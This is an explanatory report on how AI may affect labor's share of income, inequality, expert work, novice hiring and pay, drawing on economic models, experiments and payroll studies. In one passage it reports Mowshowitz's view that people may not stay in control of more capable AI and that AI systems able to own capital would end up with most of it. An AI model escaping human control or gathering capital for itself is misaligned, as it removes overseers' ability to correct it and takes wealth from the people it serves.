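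Unequal access to investments could widen the gap further. Founders, early employees and large investors often own fast-growing AI companies before the public can buy shares. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. If two families start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, but one earns 7% a year and the other 5%, the first family will have 2.6 times as much as the second after 50 years. Today a child of the poorer family could catch up by earning a high salary or starting a company. If AI does the work of employees and entrepreneurs, that child's wealth will depend only on inheritance and investment returns.

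The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by importing equipment and know-how that make their workers more productive. If production no longer needs workers, Trammell and Patel expect this catching up to slow or end.

They conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital or capital income would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

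### Objections to the zero labor share

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income could rise if capital can more easily replace labor, but he doubts that it would approach 100%. An elasticity of substitution above 1 is not enough to push the share that high, because investors stop adding capital once the return no longer covers depreciation and the reward savers require for waiting. Capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

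AI could make equipment obsolete faster, which would make it less likely that labor's share of income approaches zero. Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year. If savers also want a 3% return, an investment has to earn 33% a year before depreciation. For labor's share to approach zero, new capital would have to keep earning at least that much forever, no matter how much capital already existed.

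The point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks. Chips lose value quickly largely because newer ones do more computing per dollar, so computing capacity can keep growing even if investors spend the same amount each year. Albrecht also says that labor would become worthless if capital were a perfect substitute for it. In Restrepo's model, AI is a perfect substitute for people in every task, but people still earn the value of the computing their work saves. Albrecht is right, though, that labor's share of income could fall a long way without approaching zero, and that an economy could spend decades in that intermediate state.

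He also objects to the proposed tax. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, a 20% tax on capital income means investments must earn 5% before tax. Investors then build fewer machines, and as long as machines still make workers more productive, wages fall. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the state could give the revenue to workers, so lower wages would not necessarily leave them worse off.

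Another objection is that people will still want some things from other people, however good machines become. Trammell takes this up in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines consumers who value machine-made goods, K, and human performances, L, according to the formula

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

These consumers spend a growing share of their money on human performances as machine-made goods become more plentiful, even though machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. If there is one unit of human performance and one of machine-made goods, 9% of spending goes to people. The share rises to 52% with five units of machine-made goods and 99% with ten. Consumers eventually have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, while human performances remain scarce.

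Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to fall toward zero. His example assumes a fixed list of machine-made goods, but companies keep inventing new ones. Nobody else can sell the original Coca-Cola, yet its share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today because competitors created other drinks. AI could likewise create new entertainment that competes with human performers. People also have limited time, and a concert takes up an evening that they could spend on something machines do better. To keep a large share of income, human work therefore has to remain more attractive than anything AI can invent, not just keep a few loyal customers.

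This prediction is about the labor share, the share of income that goes to workers. Trammell says wages themselves would rise under the most straightforward assumptions, but he thinks they could fall to zero if human services were not worth the time it took to enjoy them.

Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he finds some of those assumptions implausible, particularly that people will remain in control of AI more capable than they are and that governments will enforce today's property rights indefinitely. If AI systems could own capital, he expects they would end up with most of it. If people did stay in control, he thinks society would be so rich that a very small tax could support everyone in great comfort. Extreme inequality would then matter mainly because the rich could buy political power, including the power to block the tax.

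## Whether AI lets less-qualified workers do expert work

AI that cannot do a whole job may still help people do work they lack the usual qualifications for. Autor (2024) argues in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* that AI could let more workers without elite credentials do some of what doctors, lawyers, programmers and professors do now.

His argument starts from the premise that expertise is well paid only when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median American controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380. Most controllers could work as crossing guards immediately, but a guard would need years of training to direct aircraft.

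Autor thinks computers widened the gap between experts and less-qualified workers. Computers followed written rules more cheaply than clerks could, which made clerical skills less valuable. They gave professionals faster access to information, which made their judgment more valuable. AI could narrow the gap because it can advise on cases that no written rule covers. A worker with some training could make decisions that only an expert can make today.

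Autor's main example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. Electronic medical records helped, but AI played no part. The job exists mainly because its founders set up training programs and certification, and won changes to medical regulations over the objections of the doctors' lobby. A paralegal with an excellent AI tool would face the same regulatory obstacle wherever the law allows only lawyers to give legal advice.

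Autor describes all this as something AI could achieve, "not a forecast."

### When cheaper expertise does not raise pay

If expertise pays well because it is scarce, a tool that spreads it will lower its price. Suppose lawyers in a town charge $200 an hour to draft contracts, and paralegals earn $30 an hour. If AI lets the paralegals draft contracts too, the price might fall to $80. The paralegals gain $50 an hour, the lawyers lose $120, and clients save money. But if AI lets anyone who can read draft a good contract, the price might fall to $20, and the paralegals gain nothing. To create middle-class jobs, a tool has to help people with some training much more than it helps people with none.

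Autor expects most tools to be like this. An amateur who replaces a fuse box by following a YouTube video risks a shock or a fire if the wiring differs from what the video shows. Someone with electrical training could use the same video safely. He also gives a counterexample. London cab drivers spend years memorizing the city's streets, and navigation apps have made that knowledge unnecessary. He sees a danger that AI could create a labor market where "no one is an expert because everyone is an expert."

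Another objection is that AI may not need a worker to operate it. If AI can draft the contract, check it and send it, the client can do without the paralegal as well as the lawyer. A paralegal who kept doing this work would be like Jackson and Kanik's substitutable workers, whose pay falls with the price of AI. Autor expected AI's primary role to be advising people as they made decisions. Since he wrote, software companies have released coding agents that can finish a task without supervision.

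### AI as an adviser and AI as a co-worker

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models the difference between AI that only advises and AI that can also work on its own. It measures a person's knowledge by the share of problems that person can solve. Everyone has time for one job, such as handling a customer's complaint. Each job raises a problem and produces one unit of output if someone solves it and nothing otherwise.

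Firms get the most out of experts by keeping them away from routine work. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who start the jobs. More knowledgeable people become solvers, who deal only with the problems that workers cannot solve. Each question takes up a fraction h of a solver's time, whether or not she knows the answer. If each worker can solve a share z of problems, the number of workers that one solver can support is

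n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

For example, if workers can solve 20% of problems alone, a solver can solve 90%, and each question takes half of the solver's time, she can support 2.5 workers. With her help, each worker produces 0.9 units instead of 0.2, so the team produces 2.25 units. The same people working separately would produce 1.4.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI. Every copy of it has the same knowledge, and there is more computing power than people have time to use. The table shows pay, in units of output, calculated for two of their examples. In both, people's knowledge is spread evenly from those who can solve nothing to those who can solve everything, and each question takes half of a solver's time.

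| AI available | Pay of a person who can solve no problems alone | Pay of a person who can solve half | Pay of a person who can solve all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.58 |
| Solves 42.5% of problems, only advises | 0.43 (+19%) | 0.63 (+2%) | 1.56 (−1%) |
| Solves 42.5%, can also work alone | 0.27 (−25%) | 0.50 (−20%) | 2.00 (+27%) |
| Solves 85%, only advises | 0.85 (+138%) | 0.85 (+36%) | 1.24 (−21%) |
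| Solves 85%, can also work alone | 0.43 (+19%) | 0.64 (+3%) | 2.00 (+27%) |

AI that only advises cannot produce anything without a person. Since there is more computing power than people can use, some sits idle and the price of computing power falls to zero. Someone who knows nothing can therefore take on jobs, pass the problems to an AI that solves 85% of them, and keep all the income from the ones it solves. Experts lose because the advice they used to sell is now free.

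If the same AI can also work alone, computing is no longer free, because each copy could produce 0.85 by itself. A worker whose question takes half of a copy's time has to pay for half of that output, which leaves her about 0.43. She still gains, because the AI's help is cheaper than an expert's.

She loses if the AI can work alone but solves only 42.5% of problems. This AI gives poor advice and competes with her for routine work. The best human solvers also switch from helping people like her to helping AI workers, so she has to take her questions to someone less knowledgeable. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in investment banks, where junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI takes over tasks that once involved the juniors.

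The top expert gains from either kind of AI that can work alone. She has time to answer two questions, and each answer lets a worker who would have failed produce one unit of output. Before AI, she had to share that output with human workers because they are scarce. AI workers cost only what they would produce without her help, so she keeps the full value of both answers.

People who know as much as an AI that can work alone always lose. When the AI can solve 85% of problems, the pay of a person who can also solve 85% falls from 1.00 to 0.85.

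The workers Autor wants to help therefore do best when AI gives good advice but cannot work alone. Keeping AI in that role lowers total output, because some of the computing power sits idle. With the better adviser, everyone who can solve less than about 73% of problems earns the same 0.85. They all earn more than before, but few of them would have a financial reason to study. Ide and Talamàs do not account for this effect on studying, because they treat each person's knowledge as fixed.

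Two other assumptions make the results look better for workers. The first is that advice from AI is free or nearly free. The second is that there is always more work than people and AI together can do. Ide and Talamàs also consider an economy with so much computing power that the second assumption fails. In that economy, if the AI can work alone, everyone less knowledgeable than it becomes unemployed.

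### Experiments in which weaker performers gain more

Most of the experiments that support Autor's argument test AI as an adviser. The best-known early study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer support agents as a large software company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. The tool raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. The most skilled agents gained little speed and gave slightly worse service. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Agents also seem to have learned from the tool, because when an outage cut off the suggestions, they still worked faster than before they had the tool.

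Programmers show a similar pattern. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomized trials at three companies. The trials covered 4,867 developers and gave a random subset an AI tool that suggests code as they type. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more.

A performance gap can also narrow because the best workers get worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where human agents handle several customer chats at once. An AI assistant diagnosed each customer's issue and proposed a solution. Agents with low ratings improved the most. But the ratings of the top fifth fell, and more of their customers came back within three days with the same issue. These agents spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant, which suggests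 it disrupted a routine that had worked well.

All these studies compare people who already have the same job, whereas Autor's argument is about people who would not normally get that job. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, come closer to testing his argument. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, 520 of whom had a high school diploma and less than half of a further degree. The other 654 had more education. Everyone read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria, and wrote a reply diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model.

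Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, the gap was 0.14, about a quarter as large. The less educated participants with AI also scored far higher than the more educated ones without it.

This result supports Autor's hope that AI can make up for missing qualifications, but it weakens his answer to the worry that everyone will become an expert. The less educated participants had no special training in business analysis, yet the assistant helped them more than it helped the more educated ones. Training may matter more for tasks where a mistake can start a fire than for writing an email.

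### When skilled workers gain more

AI can favor skilled workers if it takes the easy cases and leaves people the hard ones. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers in which a chatbot did the routine early work and filtered out uninterested customers. The less skilled agents became slower because they received more difficult customers. The skilled agents worked as fast as before or faster.

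AI advice can also harm people who cannot tell whether it is good. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received business advice from AI. The advice had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but businesses that had been doing well improved and those doing badly got worse. Running a business involves many decisions that a chatbot cannot observe, whereas the email task in Argentina came with all the necessary information.

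Ide and Talamàs predict that AI that works alone will mainly help the most knowledgeable people, and coding agents offer an early test. In a sample of more than 100,000 developers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Tools that suggest code raised the number of code changes developers saved by about 40%. Adding agents, including ones that work without supervision, raised the total gain to 180%. Less active developers gained more. This seems to contradict the prediction, but less active developers aren't necessarily less knowledgeable, since senior engineers may spend much of their time reviewing other people's code.

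Other studies suggest that experience helps people use agents. Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents* summarizes research by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, who found that experienced developers planned more before coding and accepted more of the agents' code. According to *Who the Agent Rewards*, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that 15% of novices' sessions with coding agents ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. However, these figures don't show who gained more from AI, because experts would also succeed more often without it. In a 2025 randomized trial that Demirer and colleagues cite, coding agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, although the agents have improved since.

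None of these studies gave some workers an AI adviser and others an AI agent that works alone, then compared who gained. The evidence that advice helps weaker performers on well-defined tasks is therefore much stronger than the evidence about who benefits from agents.

### Narrower gaps in output and in pay

AI can help novices match experts' output without equalizing their pay or raising anyone's. Suppose a company pays support agents $10 for each issue they resolve. An expert resolves three an hour and earns $30, while a novice resolves two and earns $20. AI raises the novice's output by 30%, to 2.6 issues an hour, but doesn't change the expert's. At the old rate, the novice would earn $26. But if customers have no more issues than before, the company needs fewer hours of work, and agents may compete for them by accepting $7.50 per issue. The novice then earns $19.50 an hour and the expert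 $22.50. The gap between them shrinks from $10 to $3, but both earn less per hour than before.

If the company pays by the hour instead, it could keep the novice's wage at $20 and replace the expert with a second novice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring, but they note that a firm might respond to their results by hiring more novices or developing AI that replaces agents altogether. Cruces and colleagues also decline to draw conclusions about wages.

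Pay also depends on how much customers value the extra output, so a developer who writes nearly three times as much code has little basis for demanding three times the salary. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% increase in code changes led to only a 30% increase in software releases, because people still had to review the code and prepare it. They also found more new apps in most of the app stores they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps.

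In the experiments, researchers gave everyone in the treatment group the same tool, but at work, better-paid people use AI more. Alex Imas cites a survey in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. AI could therefore narrow the gap between people who both use it while widening the gap between managers and their staff.

The Argentine experiment also gives employers a reason not to pay more. Among participants who relied heavily on the assistant, those who spent little time on the task scored as well as those who spent longer. An employer who noticed this might conclude that the worker was adding little and try using the AI alone. But when everyone later had to explain the problem without AI, those who had spent more time on the task scored 0.67 standard deviations higher. Participants chose how much time to spend,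 so this gap may exist because the more able ones worked longer.

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* warns that AI could remove the conditions in which people develop expertise. In the experiment, though, AI did no such harm on average in the short run. On questions they all answered without AI, less educated participants who had used it earlier scored slightly higher than those who had not. They still scored below the more educated participants, so an employer who needed someone to work without AI, or to notice when it was wrong, would have had a reason to pay for education.

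## What payroll and hiring records show about jobs and pay

Experiments can show that AI helps novice support agents resolve more issues, but they can't show whether employers will keep hiring novices. To find out, economists use payroll records, tax registers, online résumés and job advertisements. The best-known study of this kind is Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), which they revised in August 2026 with data through June.

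The researchers use records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. Their main sample contains only firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, and the researchers can follow these workers' ages, occupations and base pay.

The measure of AI exposure ranks occupations by ratings of how susceptible their tasks are to AI, then divides them into five groups. Software developers and bookkeeping clerks rank high, and cleaners and manual laborers rank low. The ratings estimate what AI could do, so a bookkeeper counted as highly exposed may work for a firm that doesn't use AI.

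### A 19% gap among young workers

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6%. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job loss.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be had it also grown by 10%. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups.

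The 19% figure is the gap between young workers' employment in exposed and unexposed occupations, not the share of them without jobs. Suppose an exposed occupation and an unexposed one each employ 100 young people, and ten people move from the exposed occupation to the other. The exposed occupation then has 90 and the unexposed one has 110, a gap of 18%, yet everyone still has a job. Such moves may explain part of the ADP result, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. That is still a poor result for them, since employment grew in every older age group.

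A change like this can easily go unnoticed in economy-wide statistics. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. A 19% shortfall in that group amounts to only about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

### Fewer hires and little change in pay

Employment can shrink because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed across the ADP sample. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so the employment gap between them comes from a steeper fall in hiring, not from layoffs. Young people who already work in exposed occupations are therefore no more likely to lose their jobs than before, but new graduates are less likely to be hired into similar ones. California may be an exception,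 since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that layoffs there have risen among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

The researchers found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations at any age. Averages can be misleading because a firm that stops hiring beginners is left with more senior, better-paid staff, so they also looked at two groups separately. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true of older workers too. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure.

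Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which are largest in the high-income occupations that AI affects most. A cut to bank analysts' bonuses, for example, would not appear in these records. Wages may also be slow to adjust. Even if pay per worker has not changed, an 11% fall in the number of young workers in exposed jobs means that young workers as a group earn about 11% less from those jobs.

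Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings in highly exposed US occupations rose after ChatGPT's release while unemployment did not change. AI may have made these workers more valuable. But average earnings could also rise without anyone getting a raise if employers hired fewer junior workers, and unemployment need not rise if the people who weren't hired took other jobs.

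### Which kinds of work beginners are losing

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of requests to its Claude models, which Anthropic classifies by whether the person hands over a task or works on it with the AI. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. An occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, and the difference shrank steadily with age. Where people mostly work with the AI, young people's employment showed no such decline, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

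One possible reason is that beginners and experienced workers know different kinds of things. Codified knowledge is what someone can write down and teach, such as the rules for a valid contract. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as knowing which clause a particular client will fight over. A law graduate has a lot of codified knowledge and little tacit knowledge, and AI has learned mainly from written text.

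The researchers scored each occupation on codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score depends on required education and on formally taught subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score depends on required experience, on-the-job training and activities such as coaching people and resolving conflicts. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations with high tacit scores. The codified result is no longer statistically significant after accounting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, which is unsurprising because the score is based largely on education. The tacit result remains significant after the same adjustment.

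These findings seem to conflict with Autor's hope that AI will help less experienced people do expert work. Novices usually gained the most from AI in the experiments, but the payroll records show that employers have stopped hiring them. Both can be true if demand for the work grows more slowly than each novice's output.

### Whether AI caused the gap

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same three authors' summary of the revision, says that they cannot yet answer this question definitively. Their results describe what happened to occupations exposed to AI, which differ from other occupations in many ways besides that exposure.

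Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that rising interest rates are the more likely cause. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, and they were responding to the 2025 version of the study. Their main evidence is timing. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Nearly half the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch a version of ChatGPT with security guarantees for businesses until that August, so firms across the country are unlikely to have reorganized around it by June.

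A general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or layoffs would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. Every older group would stay the same size, because people would move up from the group below. Job postings fit this explanation, since those for junior roles in exposed occupations fell no more than those for senior ones.

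In their revised study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, but this made almost no difference. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI (the top fifth) still fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. However, they measured sensitivity using interest rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected producers of goods, so they may understate how much interest rates affect offices.

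They also point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. This is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people a year, all aged 22, and nobody leaves before 26. It has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If it permanently cuts hiring to 80 a year, that group shrinks by 20 a year for four years, to 320. A single cut in late 2022 would therefore still be widening the gap in mid-2026. The widening does show that hiring has not recovered, though, and a lasting change such as AI explains that more easily than a temporary rise in interest rates.

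Using government records, Tucker at the US Census Bureau found that by mid-2025 employment of 22- to 24-year-olds had fallen 12.4% in AI-exposed industries relative to others (cited in Meng and Chen, 2026, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out*). Tucker attributes up to a quarter of this decline to monetary policy. Meng and Chen also report similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, before generative AI existed.

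Accounting for education changes the ADP results more than accounting for interest rates does. When the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point decline shrinks to 9 points and is only marginally significant. The smaller figure is the better estimate if young graduates are struggling for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is replacing what people learn in college, accounting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is better.

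The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 because people could do much of the work from home. Since that peak, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed. The first 13 points of that decline, complete by November 2022, only reversed the earlier boom, and the other 17 came afterward.

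The ADP sample may also exaggerate the gap for the country as a whole. It includes few small firms, and its main version follows only firms that survived the whole period, so it doesn't count graduates who join start-ups. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, it fell only 2 points behind, and the true difference could be zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ most on education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for part of the difference.

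The evidence for a decline in entry-level jobs is strongest in the industries that do the most knowledge work. How much of that decline AI caused is much less certain.

### Firms that hire people to install AI

Another way to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates is to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, did this with résumés and job postings covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, about 10,400 firms had done so, which was 3.7% of the firms but 16% of the jobs.

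Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters as at other firms. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. The fall in junior employment was largest in the occupations most exposed to AI and came mainly from slower hiring, as in the ADP records. In a May 2026 update of the analysis, Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that adopters had removed AI-exposed tasks from their advertisements for junior jobs but not for senior ones.

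The comparison addresses some of the objections to the ADP study. It allows for shocks that hit a whole firm, and for shocks that hit junior and senior workers differently in each industry. The researchers found no sign that junior workers at adopting firms were more sensitive to interest rates. When they dated adoption by each firm's first advertisement, junior employment did not decline beforehand. It began to fall about two quarters later and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

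But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that advertises for an AI specialist may be changing in other ways. It might have over-hired during the pandemic, for example. The fall also began very early, in the first months of 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those firms expected too much of AI, some of the jobs could come back.

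### Workers and workplaces in Denmark

The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys of AI use to government records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, law, software development, marketing, teaching and office clerking.

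After ChatGPT came out, earnings grew at the same rate for workers who used chatbots and similar workers who didn't. Users earned about 9% more than non-users if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% more if not, but these gaps were just as large before the release. Average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours would have shown up in the records, and none did. The result was the same for daily users and for those who said they saved over an hour a day.

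Even so, between 64% and 90% of users in the 11 occupations said that chatbots saved them time, and the average saving was about 3% of working hours. Most of those who saved time spent it on other tasks, and fewer than one in ten took more breaks or leisure. AI had created some of these tasks, such as checking its output or, for teachers, detecting homework written by a chatbot.

These figures allow a rough estimate of pass-through, the fraction of a productivity gain that reaches workers as pay. If saving 3% of one's time raises output by 3%, and all of that reached workers, their earnings would rise by 3%. The Danish records rule out a rise that large, but not the 1.5% rise that a pass-through of one half would produce. Workers' own reports suggest that the true figure is far lower. About 98% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. The average perceived gain was 0.19%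 where employers encouraged chatbots and 0.05% where they didn't. Dividing these gains by the 3% time saving gives a pass-through of about 6% and 2%. In earlier work on the same workers, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated it at 7% in workplaces that encouraged chatbots. All these estimates depend on people judging their time savings correctly, and many may overestimate them.

Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since 2022, and the earnings of users who had changed grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people enter better-paid work, much as Autor hopes. However, people often change occupation because the new job pays more, and the comparison is with employed Danes in general, not with other people who changed occupation. The 12-point difference is therefore weak evidence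 of how much chatbots contributed.

### Why the Danish and American results differ

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen in many exposed occupations in Denmark too. Between October 2022 and December 2024, their share of jobs in the 11 occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points from around 8%. But it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that encouragement could have reduced the share by at most a third of a point where it happened. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, so encouragement could explain at most 0.14 points of the overall fall, or less than a quarter.

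A drop of a third of a percentage point from a base of 8% is a relative fall of about 4%, so the Danish data would have shown a fall of 9%, like the one Hosseini and Lichtinger found at American adopters. But the two studies measure different things. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so the Danish study compares workplaces with more AI use to workplaces with less. Its records also end in December 2024, before coding agents and other tools that can finish a task alone came into wide use.

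Neither study can fully detect employers who have not adopted AI but are holding off hiring because they expect to adopt it. If many employers did this, junior jobs would disappear at adopters and non-adopters alike, and comparing the two groups would miss AI's effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the Danish decline, along with the state of the wider economy.

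The kind of AI may also matter. Meng and Chen cite a 2026 study in which firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, tended to hire more entry-level software engineers.

### How much job loss a null result can hide

When a study finds no effect, called a null result, either there is no effect or the measurements are too imprecise to detect it. Meng and Chen tried to work out how much job loss the American null results can rule out.

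Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent only 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI, and they reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, total employment would have fallen by only about 2%.

In the period Meng and Chen studied, each hour spent using AI saved about 0.36 hours of work. If workers in an occupation spent a tenth of their time using AI and employers cut jobs to match the time saved, employment in that occupation would fall by roughly 3.6%. Meng and Chen call this full conversion, and they ask whether employment data can rule it out.

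Meng and Chen repeated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, using a monthly government survey of households. From early 2022 to early 2026, employment grew about 1% more in occupations exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. But the survey is small enough that the true figure could be anywhere from 5% less to 8% more. The data therefore allow for a loss of up to 0.39 hours of employment for each hour of AI use. If employers had cut a job for every job's worth of time AI saved, the loss would have been 0.36 hours, so the survey might not have detected it. In a second comparison, the limit was 0.45 hours and the loss from such cuts would have been 0.35.

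This does not show that any such losses happened, and the best single estimate is that exposed occupations did slightly better than others. The calculation also assumes that employment responds to AI in the same way in every occupation. Meng and Chen made several of their choices after seeing the results, and one variation lowered the limit to 0.37, so a somewhat larger survey might have excluded full conversion. The survey does rule out mass displacement, because it would almost certainly have detected a loss of a tenth of the jobs in exposed occupations relative to others.

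The same reasoning applies to the Danish study. Workers are about 35 percentage points more likely to use chatbots if their employer encourages it, and users save about 3% of their time, so workplaces that encourage chatbots save only about 1% more time than others. The study can rule out only employment effects larger than 2%, so employers could have cut jobs by that full 1% without the study detecting it. The limit is tighter for young workers. Meng and Chen calculate that if every job cut had fallen on people aged 22 to 25, employers could have turned at most about 35% of the extra time saved into job losses.

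### The main studies compared

| Study | Population | Period | Outcome | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 3.5 to 5 million US workers at firms using ADP | November 2022 to June 2026 | Employment and base pay by age and AI exposure | 19% shortfall for ages 22 to 25 in exposed jobs; little change in base pay | Cannot separate AI from other causes; accounting for education halves a related estimate |
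| Iscenko and Curto Millet | US online job postings | September 2019 to August 2025 | Postings by AI exposure and seniority | Decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT | Timing alone cannot show what kept hiring low later |
| Chen and colleagues | US occupations | Before and after ChatGPT's release | Earnings and unemployment | Earnings rose in exposed jobs; unemployment unchanged | Fewer beginners could raise average earnings |
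| Hosseini and Lichtinger | About 65 million US workers with online résumés | 2015 to 2025 | Junior and senior employment at AI adopters | Junior employment down about 9% after six quarters | Adopters may differ from other firms in ways besides AI |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations | January 2021 to December 2024 | Earnings, hours and employment | No effect found; average effects above 2% ruled out | Ends before AI agents spread; many workers in the comparison group also used AI |
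| Meng and Chen | US workers in a household survey | Early 2022 to early 2026 | Job loss that null results can exclude | Cannot exclude job cuts matching all the time saved | Depends on assumptions, some of them chosen after seeing the results |

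## How firms divide the gains between profits and pay

An employer can gain from AI without cutting jobs. Suppose AI lets each accountant at a firm do an extra $20,000 worth of work a year. The firm has to share only as much of that as it takes to keep them, which depends on what they could earn elsewhere and how hard they are to replace.

Suppose an accountant could earn $95,000 at another firm. A replacement would cost her current firm the same amount, plus the equivalent of $10,000 a year in recruitment and lost business. She would leave if she were paid less than $95,000, and the firm would replace her if she demanded more than $105,000. If they agree on the midpoint, she earns $100,000. In every row of the table after the first, AI raises her output by $20,000.

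| Situation | Least she would accept | Most the firm would pay | Her pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $95,000 | $105,000 | $100,000 |
| Only her firm has AI | $95,000 | $105,000 | $100,000 |
| Every firm has AI, and they compete for accountants | $115,000 | $125,000 | $120,000 |
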